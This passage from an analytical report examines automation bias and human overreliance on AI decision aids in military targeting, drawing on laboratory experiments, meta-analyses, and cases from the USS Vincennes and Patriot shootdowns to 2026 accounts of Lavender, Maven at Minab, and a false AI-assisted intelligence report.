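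People can also find explanations in ordinary language convincing without checking them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when it led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. An intelligence officer who finds an AI summary clear and persuasive could become overconfident in the same way.

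### Making people think first

If people don't study the information on the screen, designers can make them think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to ask for the AI's advice, and others had to wait for it.

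People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation at once. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. A headquarters that introduced such a design could expect complaints, and tired officers might look for ways around it.

Answering before seeing the aid's advice helps because people examine the evidence before the advice can influence them, and because their own answer can then be compared with the aid's. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles, the aid's answer was much more likely to be right when the officer agreed with it. An officer who reads the aid's answer first may agree with it only for that reason, in which case the agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

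Answering before seeing the advice has drawbacks too. People may cling to their own answer when the advice is better, which would replace overreliance with underuse. Answering first also takes time. If an officer has five minutes for a target and spends three on an independent judgement, only two remain for settling a disagreement. It also doesn't help much when people have little evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants answered from memory before they heard the robot, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed.

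A headquarters could limit the extra work by asking staff for their own answer before they see the aid's in only two kinds of cases: those where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a strike near a hospital, and a random tenth of routine cases. The routine cases would provide a continuing record of how often the staff and the aid disagree.

### Training and practice

Researchers disagree about how much training can help. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency either. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice looks more hopeful, but they weren't randomly assigned to become cadets, so their training may not explain it.

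These findings are compatible if training reduces the errors without eliminating them. The content of the training probably also matters. Officers can learn from a lecture on automation bias that they may be too trusting, but not what a wrong answer from their own system looks like. Practice on cases where the system is known to fail could teach them this. It might also weaken the fixed view that Langer described, since the software would no longer behave the same way every time.

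CSET recommends thorough training for operators of decision-support systems, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends regular certification for units and an officer in each unit to record AI errors and near misses. No experiments support these recommendations. A force could test them by planting known errors in the examination and again, without warning, three months later. If operators caught the errors in the examination but missed them later, the training would have taught them to pass the examination without teaching them to stay alert.

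Planted errors are risky because a fake target left in the system by accident could lead to a real strike. They should stay in a training copy of the software, or behind a control that removes them before anyone can act on them.

### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

Most of these experiments test whether changing the display or the instructions reduces the mistakes people make with an aid. A commander also needs to know whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

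People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). This loss occurred in tasks where people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (0.19), although this gain could be due to chance. In a headquarters, approving a target resembles the first kind of task and drafting an order resembles the second.

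Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it.

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

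| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, only one of the two would have been right in about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews. To score 69 overall, people must have sided with whichever was right in about 29 of those 48. Always siding with the AI would have made them right in 33. On the same assumption, the bird task would have had about 36 such cases per 100, and people would have chosen correctly in about 31.

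In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers plan to keep updating the analysis. The first release draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone. The effect size was 0.53, which means the average person with AI would outperform about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

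That second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. Still, two sets of studies that barely overlap, one mostly of older software and the other of generative AI, support the same conclusion.

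In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself. The explanations may have helped people spot bad advice, but they could also have raised scores just by making people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. To separate the two effects, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately, as Gegoff's group did.

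Dividing the work between people and AI is a more promising remedy. The 2026 analysis compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could have been due to chance. The researchers warn that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

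A targeting staff could have software search every image for vehicles while analysts decide what the vehicles are doing. The analysts would then spend less time choosing between their own answer and the machine's. But they would not see any vehicle the software missed, so someone would still have to search a sample of the images in which it found none.

The table gives the evidence for each condition and remedy. Those marked "Trade-off" reduce one error by increasing the other, or probably do.

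| Condition or remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underuse | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady instead of varying accuracy** | Raises it when people have other tasks | Not measured | Moderate: small laboratory experiments |
| **A more accurate aid (trade-off)** | Can raise the share of wrong advice people accept, though there is less of it | Lowers it, mainly with plainer displays | Moderate: one experiment with 193 people |
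| **High workload** | Probably raises it | Unclear | Mixed: aviators followed more prompts, but interruptions had no effect on prescribing |
| **Output that is hard to check** | Probably raises it | Unclear | Moderate: a review of 40 studies, with one later experiment against |
| **Telling people about errors** | More checking, but uncertain effect on mistakes | Could raise it if people become too wary | Weak: inconsistent results |
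| **Showing reasons and calculations** | Varies: can lower it, but ambiguous detail can raise it | Lowers it, especially with a less reliable aid | Moderate: several experiments on simulated military tasks |
| **Persuasive explanations (trade-off)** | Can raise it | Probably lower it | Mixed: the two meta-analyses disagree about their benefit |
| **Answering or thinking first (trade-off)** | Lowers it | Probably raises it | Moderate for overreliance, from civilians; weak for underuse |
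| **Training and practice** | May lower it but doesn't remove it | Unclear | Weak: no experiment on targeting staffs |
| **Dividing the work** | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Weak: better overall results, but no proof of cause |

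## What combat and exercises show

Laboratory researchers can plant errors in a system and count how many of those errors people catch. After a mistake in combat, investigators have to reconstruct what the system showed, what people believed and what they had time to check. The fullest reconstructions concern the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003, which used much simpler software than today's AI. Most of what the public knows about Gaza and Iran comes from journalists and their sources.

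### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, which had some 290 people on board.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis, the combat system on the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and they blame the crew for rejecting the identification. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts them. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this still required human judgement. But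 Aegis did track the aircraft accurately, and its recordings differ from what the captain heard.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity code** | Only a code that any aircraft can send | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| **Height** | Climbing steadily, to nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending in the last half-minute |
| **Route** | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Leaving the airway to attack |

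The military code came from a separate readout, which received replies from the distance the operator had set. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the distance setting did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds the readout stayed set to the area near the airport, where it may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted this. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

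The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But the ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures were a poor guide to whether an unknown aircraft leaving a civilian airport was military.

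A petty officer who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 began reporting that it was descending, although the readout at his own position would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested that he had unconsciously changed the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout on his console. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data.

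The crew made both kinds of error within seven minutes. They relied on an identity code that probably belonged to another aircraft and ignored correct information about height. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only Aegis data. The general who reviewed Fogarty's findings thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this because the aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings, and an attacker could have struck from its true height.

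The case gives the teaming view some support, but it is also a warning, because the team's shared picture of the threat helped the mistake spread. Four people reported or believed that the aircraft was descending, and they may not have reached this conclusion independently. For the Persian Gulf, the captain had also changed the usual arrangement of posts. His most trusted air-defence officer sat beside him and also handled radio reports, while an inexperienced officer filled the post that would normally have provided a second check.

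The tool view better explains why the crew misread the equipment. An operator who knew that the readout was still set to receive signals from near the airport would have had a reason to doubt the military code. The changes Fogarty proposed would not have required a machine with a model of the crew. He recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the distance setting follow the selected aircraft, and consider showing altitude on the large screen that the captain watched.

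Eighteen miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew judged it to be a commercial flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. The judgement was easier for the Sides, which was not fighting the gunboats and did not have the aircraft flying straight at it.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot system to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged this defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions definitely succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

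With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. Yet those two made up 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 targets. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. As with the alarm for rare hostile aircraft, an officer who knew only the software's accuracy could not judge how far to trust its next warning.

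The Army had prepared its Patriot crews for a different war from the one they fought. The Board found that they had learned to trust largely automatic software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

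Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, after the previous Gulf War, but the system's reputation from that war had made the Army complacent. A general who later asked how to keep crews alert described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His description resembles the laboratory finding that people watch automation less closely when it behaves the same way for a long time.

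Bad information contributed too. The radio system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries had weak links to other units, so a Patriot crew might have had little to check the software's classification against. In some of the incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode and the aircraft was lost after a person confirmed the engagement.

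The F-18 shootdown also involved a misunderstanding between a person and the machine. After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had checked again. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

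This is the strongest case in the record for teaching people how their system divides the work with them. The officer and the software were both supposed to stop missiles, but the officer thought "ready" left the decision to fire with a person, when it was in fact the last condition the software needed to fire. Better calibrating the officer's general trust in the system would not have corrected this belief. A display warning that "ready will fire" might have, or a separate command to prepare a launcher without releasing it.

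An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His account fits the critics' argument that senior leaders, through the procedures they set, can decide how a machine's advice will be used before any operator sees it.

### What two services did with similar systems

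The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can perform many of the same functions automatically, including firing unless a person intervenes. In their 2024 comparison, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured people's. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said Army training relied on rote drills. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft.

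The comparison shows that organisations can use similar technology very differently, but not which approach is safer. Comparing error rates would require counts of each system's engagements, near misses and encounters with friendly aircraft. The contrast between the services also looks weaker without the claim that the Vincennes crew rejected Aegis's identification of an airliner.

How people act when they are unsure can matter as much as how far they trust the machine. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted in the comparison, warned that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, but also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right reply. A crew could therefore distrust the equipment, follow the manual and still fire at an airliner.

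### What exercises can add

Exercises can reveal problems before a war, but armed forces do not always fix them. The Defense Science Board noted that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many training exercises. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting solution.

The crew of the Vincennes had also trained for the Gulf in a May 1988 exercise near the Philippines, where they had to pick out attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. But the ship deployed early and missed two of the exercises that usually came first. Fogarty later proposed flying some target drones close to simulated enemies, on airliner routes and at airliner heights, with matching identity codes. This would give crews practice in holding fire, which earns no credit in an exercise that counts only successful interceptions.

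The US Air Force's recent experiments with its 505th Command and Control Wing more closely resemble the work of a headquarters. Battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, solve tactical problems with and without AI software. The Air Force reports that the software proposes many more plans than people do, and takes seconds where they take minutes. This comparison is valuable because in combat there is almost never a similar team working without the software.

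Speed and the number of options still don't fully measure how good a decision is. Suppose a team without software produces three plans, two of them workable, while software produces 30, of which 21 are workable. If checking a plan takes two minutes, a team with ten minutes can check five of the 30 and will almost certainly find one that works. Finding the best of the 30 would take an hour, which would use up the time the software saved.

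An error rate also needs a clear definition. The software might propose flawed plans 30 per cent of the time while the team adopts a flawed plan only 2 per cent of the time, because people catch most of the flawed ones. A commander cares most about the second figure. Observers would also need to record good plans that the team rejected and any options the software omitted that experienced officers would have wanted to consider. Without these measures, observers cannot tell from faster planning alone whether the software is a teammate, a tool or a system that narrows the choice too early, because all three can save time.

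### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of armed groups. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report in the magazine +972 that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that a machine chose its targets and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

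Kahn and colleagues doubt the press accounts of hurried approval. Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

These accounts disagree about how carefully people reviewed targets. Officers who approved nearly every name might simply have been applying the level of confidence their commanders had chosen. In that case, training the officers to be more sceptical would change little unless the commanders also changed that level.

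The rule implies a judgement about how the harm of acting on a wrong answer compares with that of rejecting a right one. By the calculation used earlier for the missile launcher, accepting every answer from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes sense only if the first error is at most nine times as bad as the second. Here, acting on a wrong answer can kill someone who does not belong to an armed group, and family or neighbours may die with them. Commanders may never have put the choice in these terms, but a fixed threshold commits them to some such ratio.

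If the +972 account is right, people followed wrong identifications without adequate checks, which is overreliance. If commanders knowingly accepted the errors, the staff still followed wrong identifications, but the main fault lay in the rule. Both possibilities support the critics' emphasis on institutions more than the case for making Lavender a better teammate. To decide between them, investigators would need the written rules, the time spent on each name and the number of names reviewers rejected.

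### Maven and the Minab school

In the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says the pace of this work would have been inconceivable even five years earlier. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

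US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. One target was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the system, but that questions remained in October about Maven's role.

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If reviewers had started that day and spent two hours on each target, they would have needed 83 cells working around the clock. But planners may have checked many of the targets well before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

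An early review could have been part of the problem. A careful officer might correctly approve a military building as a target, but the building's use could change before the strike. Someone would need a recent image, a local source or another record of children at the site to discover the change, because it would not appear in the old file.

With so many targets, even very good data would probably have left some mistakes. If 999 of every 1,000 target records were correct, a force striking 1,000 targets would make one wrong strike on average, and would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one. Although this does not excuse the strike, it shows that an accuracy standard that sounds high may be too low for a large attack. A commander could reasonably reserve extra checks for buildings where a mistake would kill many civilians.

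On the available evidence, bad data best describes the failure at Minab. It would also be overreliance if officers accepted Maven's recommendation without a check they could have made. If people had already put the school on a list before Maven processed that list, human planners made the first mistake and the software may only have passed it on.

Summers notes that in British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. Both depend on the same description of the target, so if a school is described as a military building, both can reason sensibly and still approve the strike. Adding approvers helps only if at least one of them has an independent source of information. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at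 a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch newer information that is in the system but has not reached the target record. It would help less where all the information is old. Officers might also take a completed review as proof that the site is still military, much as the air-defence officer in the earlier example took an unmarked aircraft to be hostile. A display could reduce this risk by showing the date of the latest independent evidence about the building as well as that of the latest software review.

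A visible date would serve both the tool view, because it helps an officer judge an individual recommendation, and the teaming view, because it makes the system's state easier to observe. Minab is evidence for the critics' claim that approving many targets quickly is dangerous, but not yet for their separate claim that software hides better options, because none of these accounts shows which alternatives commanders saw.

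### The report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. They believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because an analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo in an "entirely false" intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

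Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but he says CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used AI. The software may have invented the cargo or misread a genuine document. The analyst may have failed to check a clear answer, or checked it against another bad source. If the AI's output was wrong and the analyst followed it, this was overreliance, but not necessarily automation bias.

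Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

The report's readers had a harder task than the analyst. An officer using a decision aid knows that a machine produced the advice, but a commander who receives a finished report under an analyst's name may assume that a person found and compared the sources. If nobody mentions the AI, the commander can't adjust for its weaknesses. Staff could reduce this problem by marking which claims came from AI and attaching the original evidence for any claim that could lead to the use of force.

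The incident therefore gives some support to critics who worry about what happens before a commander receives advice, because the false report made boarding the ship look necessary. It also shows that a later check can work, since someone found the mistake before the boarding. Other headquarters can't copy that check without knowing who found the mistake and how.

### Errors that nobody counts

Most of these cases are public because people died or a crisis nearly broke out. A staff that rejects a wrong target seldom makes the news. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Nobody knows how many less dramatic false alarms other officers have rejected, or how many correct warnings they have dismissed.

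Counting only known AI failures can make a safer system look worse. Suppose one headquarters uses AI to assess 10,000 targets and receives 500 wrong recommendations. Its staff catch 490, but the other ten lead to wrong strikes. Another headquarters assesses the same targets without AI and makes 30 wrong strikes. A search for accidents involving AI would find the first headquarters' ten and none of the second's 30. It would also miss the 490 errors the staff caught, which are the best evidence of how well they supervised the system.

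The Patriot figures are unusual because they include successes and the number of friendly flights as well as the accidents. Even these figures are not enough to determine how many people the nine Iraqi missiles would have killed, or whether crews with more control would have intercepted all nine without shooting down the two aircraft.

Witnesses can be wrong even when they agree, and investigators of the Vincennes shootdown needed the ship's recordings to find the error. Several crew members remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but Aegis recorded that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's official report still described a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet.

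Those recordings also had gaps. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his main advisers had done at their consoles, so they could not establish which information each had called up. For Lavender, Minab and the Chinese ship, the public has no comparable recordings to compare with the accounts of the people involved, so it can't tell whether those who approved the decisions overlooked a warning on their screens or never received one.
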